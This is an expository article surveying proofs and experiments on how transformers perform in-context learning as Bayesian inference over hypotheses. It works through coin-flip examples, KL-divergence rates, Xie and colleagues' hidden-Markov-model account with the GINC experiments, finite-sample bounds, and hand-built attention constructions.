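# Provable in-context learning in transformers: inferring which hypothesis generated a prompt

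## The problem and what there is to prove

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to carry out a task after a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind present-day language models. For example, a user types three English words, each with its French translation, then a fourth English word alone, and the model supplies the French even though the user never mentioned translation. The model acts as though it had inferred from the three pairs what kind of process produced them. Theorists have tried to prove when a transformer does this.

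*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and gave in-context learning its name. The paper describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The inner loop runs inside a single prompt, where the weights stay fixed and only the examples vary. Brown and colleagues typically put between 10 and 100 examples into a prompt, as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) could hold. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no example to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. The examples barely helped on some other tasks. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with a full set of examples.

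Brown and colleagues also raised a question that has stayed relevant longer than those scores. They could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from scratch when prompted or recognised tasks it had already met in pretraining. They suspected that the answer varied by task, since unscrambling words looked like something the model learned on the spot, while translation clearly had to come from pretraining. Much of the theory starts from recognition. Theorists assume a set of hypotheses, each a candidate for the process that generated the examples, and study how well a pretrained network can use the prompt to choose among them.

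### Why regression, and the formal setting

Natural text is poorly suited to proofs because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks behind a web corpus. Without that distribution, we can't calculate how confident a model should be after three examples. For this reason, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) use artificial tasks in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, where they can calculate the right answer exactly.

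*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers from scratch on only small regression problems. Each prompt used a newly drawn weight vector w with 20 entries. It contained randomly drawn inputs x, each paired with the inner product of w and x as its output, and the network had to predict the output at one further input. On new weight vectors, the trained network's predictions came very close to those of ordinary least squares, the textbook method for this problem. Networks trained on prompts generated by decision trees or small neural networks learned to predict the outputs of those functions instead. Because w comes from a continuous distribution, the test w almost surely never appeared in training, and in 20 dimensions even a close match is rare. Looking up a stored answer is therefore not a plausible explanation.

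Most of the theorems use some version of this set-up. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, state it in a fairly general form:

1. Draw a task family, such as linear functions, and then draw one function f from that family. This function is the hypothesis, and the two draws together define the pretraining prior.
2. Draw inputs independently from a fixed distribution. For each one, compute the output y = f(x) + noise, where the noise has mean zero.
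3. Give the model the resulting pairs together with one more input, the query, and score its prediction by squared error.

Pretraining repeats this N times, with a new hypothesis for every prompt. The model receives the pairs but not f. At test time, the same procedure produces a new prompt, so its hypothesis comes from the same prior as those in pretraining. This is a strong but convenient assumption. The setting also differs from language in that the pairs are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, so their order carries no information. Assuming independence is reasonable for a shuffled list of demonstrations but wrong for a conversation.

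### Attention, in three versions

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the prompt. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) encode each example in a regression prompt as a vector with x stacked on top of y, and the query as a vector with a zero in place of its output. Learned matrices turn each example into a key k and a value v, and turn the final position, which holds the query, into a vector q. (The attention literature also calls q the "query", but here q is a vector the layer computes from the query.) The output at the final position is a weighted sum of the values, and the three versions of attention differ only in the weights.

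Softmax attention is the standard form, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}\, v_i$$

Here n is the number of examples and d_k is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and an example whose key matches q much better than the others gets nearly all the weight. Practical models use this version, but it is hard to analyze in proofs because every weight depends on every example through the denominator. Wakayama and Suzuki name this coupling as the main obstacle to extending their finite-data bound to softmax.

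Linear attention drops the exponentials and the denominator and keeps the raw similarity scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q\cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The weights can now be negative and need not sum to one, but the output is a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, so averages over random prompts can be computed by hand. The link between attention and gradient descent is also easiest to see in this form, as in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022).

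Uniform attention gives every example the same weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

All the work then falls to the ordinary feedforward networks on either side, one that turns each pair into a value and one that combines the average with the query. Wakayama and Suzuki justify the choice by the independence of the examples: if their order is irrelevant to the right answer, an average that ignores order need not lose anything on that account. (Papers differ on whether the final position also enters these sums. The difference is minor.)

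### Bayes' rule on two coins

The smallest case has two hypotheses and no inputs. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.5. Someone picks one of them at random, flips it 10 times and gets 8 heads. The task is to infer which coin it is and the chance that the next flip is heads.

The prior is the pair of probabilities before any flips, here one half each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed flips. For a particular sequence with 8 heads and 2 tails, the likelihood is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.00671 under coin A and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.000977 under coin B. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 6.87, so the posterior odds in favour of coin A are 6.87 to 1. The posterior probability of coin A is 6.87/7.87 = 0.873, which leaves 0.127 for coin B.

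The Bayes predictor averages the two coins' forecasts with these probabilities as weights:

$$0.873\times 0.8 + 0.127\times 0.5 = 0.762$$

This is neither coin's true value. The Bayes predictor does not settle on a hypothesis; it hedges, by an amount that the evidence fixes.

The forecast also depends on the prior. If coin A had a prior probability of 0.01, the same ten flips would raise its probability to 0.065, and the forecast would be 0.52. If every bias between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, the forecast would be (1 + heads)/(2 + flips), which is 0.75. *BayesBench* (2026) uses this last formula as the reference when it tests language models on coin-flip prompts, and *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also builds its test on biased coins. The experimenter chooses the prior in the synthetic setting but does not know what prior a language model has acquired from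 pretraining.

When hypotheses come in families, Bayes' rule averages the likelihood over each family's members before comparing the families. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) gives an example in which a function maps 16 symbols to 16 symbols. The function is either a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around (there are 16 of these), or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping (there are about 2 × 10¹³). Both families are equally likely at the start. One input–output pair is no evidence either way, because each family gives it probability 1/16. A second pair that fits the same rotation brings the odds to 15 to 1 for the rotations, and a third brings them to 210 to 1, a posterior of 0.995. The rotations are favored without any added preference for simple explanations, because the smaller family spreads its probability over fewer functions and so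 gives more to each one that fits. Dalal and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues (2021) with the first theoretical account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

How fast such odds grow depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over outcomes y it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

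KL(P‖Q) is the average amount by which one observation raises the log odds of P against Q when P is the truth. For the coins, KL(A‖B) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. Eight heads in ten is exactly coin A's average, so ten flips add 10 × 0.193 = 1.93 to the log odds, and e to the power 1.93 is the 6.87 from before, up to rounding. Forty heads in fifty flips would bring the odds to about 15,000 to 1. KL is not symmetric. KL(B‖A) is 0.223, so evidence builds up a little faster when the coin is B. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case no number of flips can tell them apart.

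### Two sources of error

Squared error splits cleanly into a part that belongs to the model and a part that belongs to the problem. Fix a prompt P. Write f for the true noise-free value at the query, M for the model's prediction and B for the Bayes predictor, which is the average of f under the posterior. Since f − M = (f − B) + (B − M), squaring and averaging over the posterior gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\mid P\big]=(M-B)^2+2(B-M)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f-B\mid P\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-B)^2\mid P\big]$$

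Once the prompt is fixed, M and B are just numbers. The middle term vanishes because B is by definition the average of f given the prompt. Averaging what is left over all prompts gives

$$\text{risk}=\text{Bayes gap}+\text{posterior variance}$$

Wakayama and Suzuki build their theory on this identity and also average both terms over prompt lengths. The identity is a classical fact about squared loss and holds for any predictor, not only transformers.

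In the coin example, let f be the true coin's chance of heads. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the posterior variance is 0.0100, and no model can avoid it. A model that commits to the more likely coin and answers 0.8 adds a Bayes gap of 0.0015. A model that ignores the flips and answers 0.65, the average before any evidence, adds 0.0125, which more than doubles the total. The Bayes predictor is optimal only on average over the prior. If the coin is A, the answer 0.8 is exactly right and the Bayes predictor is off by 0.038.

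The posterior variance depends on the prior, the noise, the distribution of inputs and the number of examples in the prompt. More examples lower it on average, but more pretraining does not change it. In a noise-free version of the 20-dimensional problem, with standard Gaussian weights and inputs, each example determines the weight vector along one more direction, until all 20 are known. The expected posterior variance, which here equals the expected squared error of the Bayes predictor, is therefore 20 with no examples, 10 after ten, and zero after twenty.

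The Bayes gap is where the transformer comes in. It depends on what the architecture can express, on how many pretraining prompts there were and how long, and on what the training procedure did with them. It also depends on whether the test prompts resemble the pretraining prompts, since a network may match the Bayes predictor closely on familiar inputs and drift away from it elsewhere. (If the score uses noisy outputs instead of f, the noise variance appears as a third term that nobody can influence.)

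Language models train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) shows that the expected training loss equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayes predictor's distribution to the model's, plus a constant, so the Bayes predictor minimizes this loss too. This does not guarantee that pretraining produces Bayesian inference. Agarwal and colleagues, who prove a version of the same result, point out that it identifies the best possible function but leaves open whether any given architecture can represent or learn it.

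### Four claims that need four proofs

A statement such as "transformers provably infer the task from the prompt" can mean at least four things: that the examples identify the hypothesis, that some transformer can compute the inference, that the best fit to finite pretraining data approximates that inference, or that gradient training reaches that fit. Proving one does not prove the others. This follows a familiar division in deep learning theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats three questions separately, each with its own assumptions: what a network can represent, what optimisation finds, and what generalises beyond the training data.

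Whether the examples identify the hypothesis is a matter of probability alone. Enough flips will distinguish coin A from coin B, but no number of flips will distinguish two coins of equal bias. Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem on how the posterior settles on the right task family is also purely about probability and involves no network. Good prediction does not always require identification, since two hypotheses may differ somewhere and still agree at the query.

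A transformer can compute the inference only if suitable weights exist, and for some architectures they don't, even with just two coins to tell apart. Suppose a uniform-attention layer averages the flips and passes on only the average. Its output is the same after 8 heads in 10 flips as after 80 in 100, but the odds for coin A are about 7 to 1 in the first case and over 200 million to 1 in the second. The network therefore needs another way to get the number of flips. A construction that provides it proves that suitable weights exist, but they may be weights that no training run would ever produce.

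Finite pretraining data brings a different difficulty. If only 20 prompts in the pretraining set start with 8 heads in 10 flips, a very flexible model can fit them by storing the share that continued with heads. That share varies around 0.762 with a standard error of 0.095, so the expected Bayes gap on this prompt is 0.009, nearly as large as the posterior variance. The best fit misses the right answer even though the network class contains it. Wakayama and Suzuki's finite-data theorem bounds this kind of error together with the error from the limits of the architecture. A bound on the best fit's error that shrinks to zero must include a proof that some network in the class comes close to the Bayes predictor, but the existence of such a network does not guarantee that the best fit is close, as the 20 prompts show.

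That theorem applies to the network with the lowest error on the pretraining set, but does not show that training finds this network. A transformer's loss is not a convex function of its weights, even with a single layer of linear attention, so gradient descent could in principle stall at a poor solution when a good one exists. Zhang and colleagues started from this gap. Earlier papers had shown how to set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves linear regression in context, but not why gradient-based training should arrive at a similar solution.

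## Separation between hypotheses and how fast the posterior settles

When there are finitely many hypotheses, how fast examples identify the right one depends mainly on how much the others differ from it. With the two coins, each flip added an average of 0.193 nats of evidence for coin A (a nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural), so the odds for coin A reached about 15,000 to 1 after an average run of 50 flips.

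Individual runs vary widely around that average. Replacing one head with a tail divides the odds by 4, and the number of heads in 50 flips typically differs from 40 by about three. With 37 heads the odds are about 240 to 1 in favor of coin A, and with 43 they are about 980,000 to 1. In roughly one run in 70, coin A lands heads 33 times or fewer and the evidence favors coin B. Such runs become rarer with more flips, because the average log odds grow in proportion to the number of flips, while their spread grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

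### Exponential decay of the wrong hypotheses

The same calculation works for any finite set. Suppose that hypothesis h* generated the prompt, that h is a rival, and that the examples z₁, …, zₙ are independent given the hypothesis. Writing π for the prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(h\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)}{P(h^*\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)}=\ln\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(h^*)}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(z_i\mid h^*)}{p(z_i\mid h)}$$

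Each term of the sum is the evidence from one example, and its expected value is KL(h*‖h). By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by n approaches that divergence, so the odds on h shrink roughly as e^(−n·KL(h*‖h)). They shrink most slowly for the wrong hypothesis with the smallest divergence, Δ, so the total weight of all the wrong hypotheses falls roughly as e^(−nΔ).

The prior changes the posterior's starting point but not its rate. A prior of 0.01 on coin A puts it 4.6 nats behind, which takes about 24 flips to offset. The number of rivals also matters only through its logarithm, so a million equally likely rivals, each 0.193 nats away, require about 72 extra examples. A closer rival slows the posterior much more. If a coin C lands heads with probability 0.75, its divergence from coin A is only 0.0070 nats, so 50 flips favor A over C by only about 1.4 to 1, and reaching odds of 15,000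 to 1 takes nearly 1,400 flips.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, turn this argument into a bound on a model's prediction. Let M be the probability that the model gives to an output y after N examples, and p the probability under the true hypothesis. With probability one, for all large enough N,

$$|M-p|\le \beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon_M$$

The competing hypothesis that is hardest to distinguish from the true one determines α. The constant β accounts for the prior and the query, and ε_M is the model's deviation from the Bayes predictor. For separation, the theorem requires only a positive divergence between every pair of hypotheses, however small. The tradeoff is that it gives no figure for how large N must be.

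Tong and colleagues checked the rate on arithmetic modulo 17, where the hidden operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication and 5% of the outputs were wrong. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it provides no evidence. An input for which all three give different results provides 5.4 nats of evidence on average. They varied the share of these informative inputs, computed the exact posterior, and trained five small two-layer transformers to infer the operation. The table shows the average error, which for exact inference is the posterior weight on the two wrong operations.

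| Examples | Exact, 25% informative | Trained, 25% informative | Exact, all informative | Trained, all informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.660 | 0.041 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.558 | 0.0003 | 0.183 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.287 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.014 |
| 64 | 0.00000001 | 0.048 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.003 |

The trained networks improve with more examples and with more informative ones, as the theory predicts, but far more slowly than exact inference. After 16 informative examples, the prompt contains enough information to identify the hypothesis, so nearly all of the remaining 1.4% error comes from the network. In the bound, this error is part of ε_M, which the exponential argument does not address.

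### Prompts that splice examples together

The calculation so far assumes that a prompt looks like pretraining data, but a language model's prompts usually don't. Web pages, for example, rarely consist of name and nationality pairs separated by line breaks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether inference can still work despite this mismatch.

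Xie and colleagues generate documents from hidden Markov models. Such a model has a set of unseen states. At each step it moves at random from the current state to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each state emits one visible token. For each document, they first draw a hypothesis θ, which they call a concept, and this fixes the transition probabilities for the whole document. (*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) adopts the same setting and combines the separate models into one large hidden Markov model.) One hypothesis might produce biographies, which tend to move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer from the early sentences which hypothesis generated the document.

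A prompt comes about differently:

1. Choose one hypothesis θ* for the whole prompt.
2. For each example, draw a fresh starting state and let θ* generate k tokens. The first k − 1 are the input and the last is the output.
3. Put a delimiter, such as a line break, after each example.
4. End with a query of k − 1 tokens, whose next token the model must predict.

In the biography case, the prompt contains "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that almost never occurs in real biographies. Every join between examples adds an unlikely transition like this. The joins also mean that the evidence from each example can't simply be added up. Under the pretraining distribution, the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so the examples are not independent even for a known θ.

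The proof compares the probability of the whole prompt under a rival θ with its probability under θ*. The delimiter makes this manageable. Only certain hidden states can emit it, so a visible delimiter narrows down the current state. Xie and colleagues use this to split the prompt's probability into one factor per example, at the price of a bounded error in each factor. Per example, the log of the ratio then tends to a limit below

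$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)+\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

KL_j is the average divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions of the j-th token in an example, given the tokens before it. ε_start bounds the error from drawing fresh starting states, and ε_delim bounds the error from the delimiters. The distinguishability condition requires the sum of the divergences to exceed ε_start + ε_delim for every rival hypothesis. If it does, each rival's weight relative to θ* goes to zero exponentially in the number of examples, leaving only θ* in the Bayesian average.

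Predictions of the query's starting state can be wrong even under the correct hypothesis. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's starting states resemble those that follow a delimiter in ordinary documents closely enough that this error cannot change which output is most likely. Their first theorem then shows that, as the number of examples goes to infinity, the pretraining distribution's most likely output for the query becomes the most likely output under the distribution that generated the prompt, and the error rate approaches the lowest possible.

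The condition does not depend on the number of examples. Each new example adds both evidence and another join, so if the error from the joins outweighs the evidence in one example, the proof gives no guarantee however many examples are added. Longer examples do help, because they add evidence without adding joins. Suppose each token supplies 0.1 nats and the error terms come to 0.8 nats per example. Examples of 5 tokens fail the condition by 0.3 nats, while examples of 10 tokens pass it by 0.2, and 50 of the longer examples reduce a rival's relative weight to about e⁻¹⁰. Input tokens count as much as output tokens, since both come from θ*.

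In the coin example, any positive divergence was enough, but here the divergence must exceed this threshold. The threshold can be high because its term ε_start equals ln(1/c), where c is the smallest probability with which θ* starts in any one hidden state. With 100 hidden states, c is at most 1/100, so ε_start is at least 4.6 nats, as much evidence as 24 flips supply against coin B.

### The GINC experiments

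Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. Each hidden state combines one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties, and a table gives the token for each pair. The five hypotheses differ in how the property changes from step to step. The team generated 1,000 documents from these hypotheses, about 10 million tokens in all. They trained GPT-2-style transformers of three sizes on the documents, as well as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and has no attention. The prompts held up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens. The team counted the most likely token as the correct answer, so a perfect predictor would score 100%.

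Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theorem suggests. The table gives the percentages for 64 examples of 10 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
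| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token then reveals more about the hidden state. The other comparison in the table fits the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the LSTM predicted new documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but beat them on prompts by more than 11 points. The theorem assumes a perfect fit to the pretraining distribution, and among these imperfect models, pretraining loss was a poor predictor of how well each one inferred the hypothesis. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models.

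The team also removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. A transformer trained on a single hypothesis did not improve with more examples. Another, trained on random transitions, also failed to learn in context, even though its training data included every pair of neighbouring tokens. Both results fit the account, since inferring a hypothesis would not have helped either network during pretraining. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new hypotheses. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that θ* belongs to the pretraining set.

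The theorem is about infinitely many examples, so it explains little about prompts with only four. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and in one variant of the dataset, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none before it recovered. Example length had a small effect on GPT-3, which scored 70.7% on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, with five long examples and 69.8% with five short ones.

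### Hypotheses too close to distinguish

If a rival fails the distinguishability condition, its divergences over the k tokens add up to no more than the two error terms, whose sum does not grow with k. Averaged over the tokens, the rival's predictions must therefore be close to those of θ*, and they get closer as the examples get longer. A predictor that settles on such a rival should do almost as well as one that settles on θ*.

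This argument has a gap, because only the last token of the query counts. A rival hypothesis could match θ* on every input token and differ only on the output. Xie and colleagues close the gap in two ways. Their second theorem assumes that the hypotheses vary smoothly with a parameter, which rules out a sudden difference at the last position. The third theorem drops smoothness but assumes that the query's length is random, so that it can end anywhere from the second to the last position of an example, and the error becomes an average over those positions.

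In both cases the excess error rate, in the limit of infinitely many examples, is at most g⁻¹(C/(k − 1)). The constant C grows with the error terms, and g is the function

$$g(\delta)=\tfrac12\big[(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)+(1+\delta)\ln(1+\delta)\big]$$

Xie and colleagues treat the inverse of g as roughly linear and conclude that the excess error falls about as 1/k. This is too optimistic for long examples. Near zero, g(δ) is close to δ²/2, so its inverse behaves like a square root and the guaranteed rate is nearer 1/√k. Making the examples 100 times longer therefore cuts the bound by a factor of 10. For a fixed k, the bound stays above zero however many examples the prompt contains.

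### A finite number of examples

A limit theorem is of limited use for few-shot prompts. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a bound for a finite number of examples and allow for a model that has learned the pretraining distribution imperfectly. They keep the mixture of hypotheses but drop the hidden Markov models. Each hypothesis can be any distribution over text that satisfies three conditions:

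- Text before a line break is nearly independent of text after it. The probability of the joined text and the product of the separate probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1/c₁.
- Every token has a probability above c₂ after any text whatever, so no join can make a prompt impossible.
- Every hypothesis has a prior probability of at least c₃, which also limits their number to 1/c₃.

Write T for the length of an example in tokens and KL for the divergence of a rival from the true hypothesis per example. Their central lemma is that, after k examples, the probability of the prompt under the rival, divided by its probability under the true hypothesis, is below

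$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{k}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}-8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}\Big]\Big)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that k exceeds 16T² ln²(1/c₂) ln(1/δ)/KL². The decay is again exponential, and again the evidence must first pay for the joins. The proof adds up the log ratios of the separate examples, charges a fixed penalty for each join, and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its mean. The required number of examples grows only polynomially in the example length, in 1/KL, and in the logarithms of the desired accuracy and confidence. This is what Wies and colleagues mean by a polynomial sample bound.

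The conditions are numerically demanding. Since the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, c₂ must be smaller than one over the vocabulary size. The threshold therefore exceeds 31 nats per example for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, and 86 for 50,000 tokens. An example of T tokens cannot carry more than T ln(1/c₂) nats, so the lemma never applies to examples of eight tokens or fewer. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.01, examples of 20 tokens and a divergence of 50 nats, the bound requires 163 examples for 95% confidence, although a single example already provides overwhelming evidence on average. The main theorem states the threshold without the factor 8, but its proof relies on the lemma, which needs that factor.

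Part of the threshold allows for mislabelled examples. The lemma still holds when the prompt's outputs are random, because the inputs can be enough to identify the hypothesis. For example, a list of film reviews suggests a sentiment task whatever labels follow them. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. They add that labels should matter when they are the main difference between two tasks, as when one rule marks good reviews "positive" and another marks them "negative".

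### Imperfect pretraining and near-ties

To allow for imperfect pretraining, Wies and colleagues assume that the model's next-token probabilities are never off by more than e, whatever the preceding text. If the best output for a query is more probable than an alternative by at least 8e under the true hypothesis, then after enough examples it is still more probable by at least 2e under the pretraining distribution, and errors of size e cannot reverse the order. If the difference is smaller than 8e, the model may choose the wrong output, but this raises the error rate by less than 8e. Pretraining until e is at most ε/8 therefore keeps the excess error below ε.

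This argument concerns two nearly tied outputs under one hypothesis. The separation condition excludes nearly identical hypotheses from the theorem, and the relevant results for those are from Xie and colleagues. The theorem also limits how close the outputs can be, because it requires every task's best output to lead by at least 4(1 − c₁²). A lead cannot exceed 1, so c₁ must be at least 0.87. A lead as small as 0.04 is allowed only if c₁ is at least 0.995, which requires the text on either side of a line break to be almost independent.

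The definition of efficient learning also differs slightly between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, sample sizes must be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Wies and colleagues tightened this in the published version to polynomial in log(1/ε) and log(1/δ), for both pretraining and the prompt. Their assumption about pretraining gives only the weaker rate, so the stronger claim is supported for the examples in the prompt but not for the pretraining data.

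### Prediction without identification

Separation between the hypotheses lets the posterior identify the true one at an exponential rate. Good average prediction requires less separation. Suppose coins A, B and C are equally likely at first and 50 flips give 40 heads. Coin A then has a posterior probability of 0.59 and coin C of 0.41, so it is still unclear which of the two was flipped. The Bayes predictor's forecast is nevertheless 0.779, which is within 0.021 of coin A's 0.8. Identifying the coin as A would take hundreds more flips and improve the forecast by at most 0.021.

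A classical argument makes this general. The Bayes predictor gives any sequence of data a probability of at least π(h*) times the probability that h* gives it, since h* is one term in the average. Taking logarithms, its total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows h* by at most ln(1/π(h*)). For the three coins, the total excess is at most 1.1 nats over any number of flips, which averages to at most 0.0011 nats per flip over 1,000 flips. The bound doesn't depend on the divergence between hypotheses, so it holds however close together the coins are, but the average excess it guarantees falls only as 1/n instead of exponentially.

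Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a related result about the posterior itself. They measure how far each hypothesis is from the true one with a Rényi divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and average this distance over the posterior. After T observations the expected distance per observation is at most of order ln(1/π(h*))/T, plus a term of order (ln T)/T. The posterior may stay spread over many hypotheses, but those that keep substantial weight must generate nearly the same data as the true one. The theorem needs no minimum distance between hypotheses, which makes it suitable for continuous families, where every hypothesis has rivals arbitrarily close to it. (Wakayama and Suzuki do require separation, but only between whole task families.)

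These guarantees are averages over typical data, and a particular query can be atypical. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. "Capital" and "largest city" fit both pairs equally well but give different answers for the USA. The two rules differ clearly across the world's countries as a whole, but they agree on Japan and France. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out "capital". The separation between two hypotheses depends on how someone draws the examples, and a user who picks them by hand may choose ones that fit both hypotheses.

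The joins between examples in the prompt also weaken the 1/n guarantee. The bound on total log loss covers every token, including the unlikely ones where a new example begins. If a wrong hypothesis predicts the joins better than θ* does, its lower loss there can offset its higher loss on the outputs, and this can happen with every example. This is why Xie and colleagues' result includes an excess error that more examples do not remove.

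Xie and colleagues also assume that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly, while Wies and colleagues allow an error but bound it after every possible text, however rare. Ordinary training measures only the average loss over pretraining documents, which can be low even when neither assumption holds. If prompts of a certain format make up one billionth of those documents, a model could be badly wrong on all those prompts and its average loss would barely change. The LSTM and the transformers on GINC are a mild case of the same problem, with almost equal losses on documents but very different accuracies on prompts.

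Neither paper proves anything about the weights of a transformer or uses attention in its proof. The theorems would apply equally to an LSTM or to a lookup table that stored the right probabilities.

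## How attention layers can carry out the inference

To show that attention layers can carry out the inference, theorists write down a network's weights by hand and prove what it outputs. The network has to compute its answers because a lookup table covering every possible prompt would be far too large to build. In some constructions, the network scores every hypothesis against the examples, as Bayes' rule does. In others, it runs a standard statistical method, with each step taking one or a few layers.

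### Scoring every hypothesis

With a finite list of hypotheses, a network can follow Bayes' rule directly. It computes the log-likelihood of each example under each hypothesis, sums these over the examples, adds the log priors, and applies a softmax to get the posterior weights. Feed-forward layers can compute the log-likelihoods and the softmax, because they can approximate almost any function of the numbers at one position. Attention has to sum over the examples, because they are at different positions.

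Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a general theorem along these lines. Their network has three blocks, each with one softmax attention head followed by a feed-forward layer. For M candidate functions g₁, …, g_M, every position holds a vector of 4M + 1 numbers. The computation runs as follows:

1. The first feed-forward layer writes two copies of each example's log-likelihoods under all M candidates. At the query it writes log g_m(x), the logarithm of each candidate's prediction, in the first copy's place and zeros in the second's.
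2. The second block's attention has zero key and query matrices. All scores are then equal, so the softmax gives each of the n + 1 positions the same weight, and the query position receives the averages.
3. The second feed-forward layer multiplies the averages by n + 1 to recover the sums, exponentiates them, adds over the candidates and divides the first total by the second. The result is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by their likelihoods.
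4. The third feed-forward layer clips the result to the range that contains all the candidates' values.

The attention in the first and third blocks does nothing. As with the coin flips, averaging discards the number of examples. Ma and colleagues get around this with a marker that is 1 at the query and 0 at the examples. Uniform attention turns the marker into 1/(n + 1), and the next feed-forward layer reads the prompt's length from it. (Taking log g_m(x) also requires positive predictions, but one can add a constant to all the candidates and subtract it at the end.)

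In a small case, the candidates are y = x, y = 2x and y = 3x, with equal prior probability and normal noise of variance 1. The prompt contains the examples (1, 1.2) and (2, 3.4) and the query x = 3. An example's log-likelihood under each candidate is minus half its squared residual, plus a constant that is the same for all candidates.

| | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of (1, 1.2) | −0.02 | −0.32 | −1.62 |
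| Log-likelihood of (2, 3.4) | −0.98 | −0.18 | −3.38 |
| Average over three positions | −0.333 | −0.167 | −1.667 |
| Average times three | −1.00 | −0.50 | −5.00 |
| Posterior weight | 0.375 | 0.618 | 0.007 |
| Prediction at x = 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The weighted average of the predictions is 4.90. Without the rescaling, the posterior weights would be 0.41, 0.48 and 0.11, and they would stay about this spread out even if many more similar examples followed. If slope 1 had a prior probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, adding the log priors would lower the prediction to 3.52.

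For a continuous prior, Ma and colleagues draw the M candidates at random from the prior, so the log priors drop out. The theorem states that for any ε > 0 and any maximum prompt length, some network of this kind has a Bayes gap of at most ε at every length up to the maximum. The hypotheses need not be separated, but the functions and the noise density must be bounded. The theorem does not bound the size of the weights or the width of the feed-forward layers. The first feed-forward layer must become more accurate as the maximum length grows, because the rescaling multiplies its errors by n + 1.

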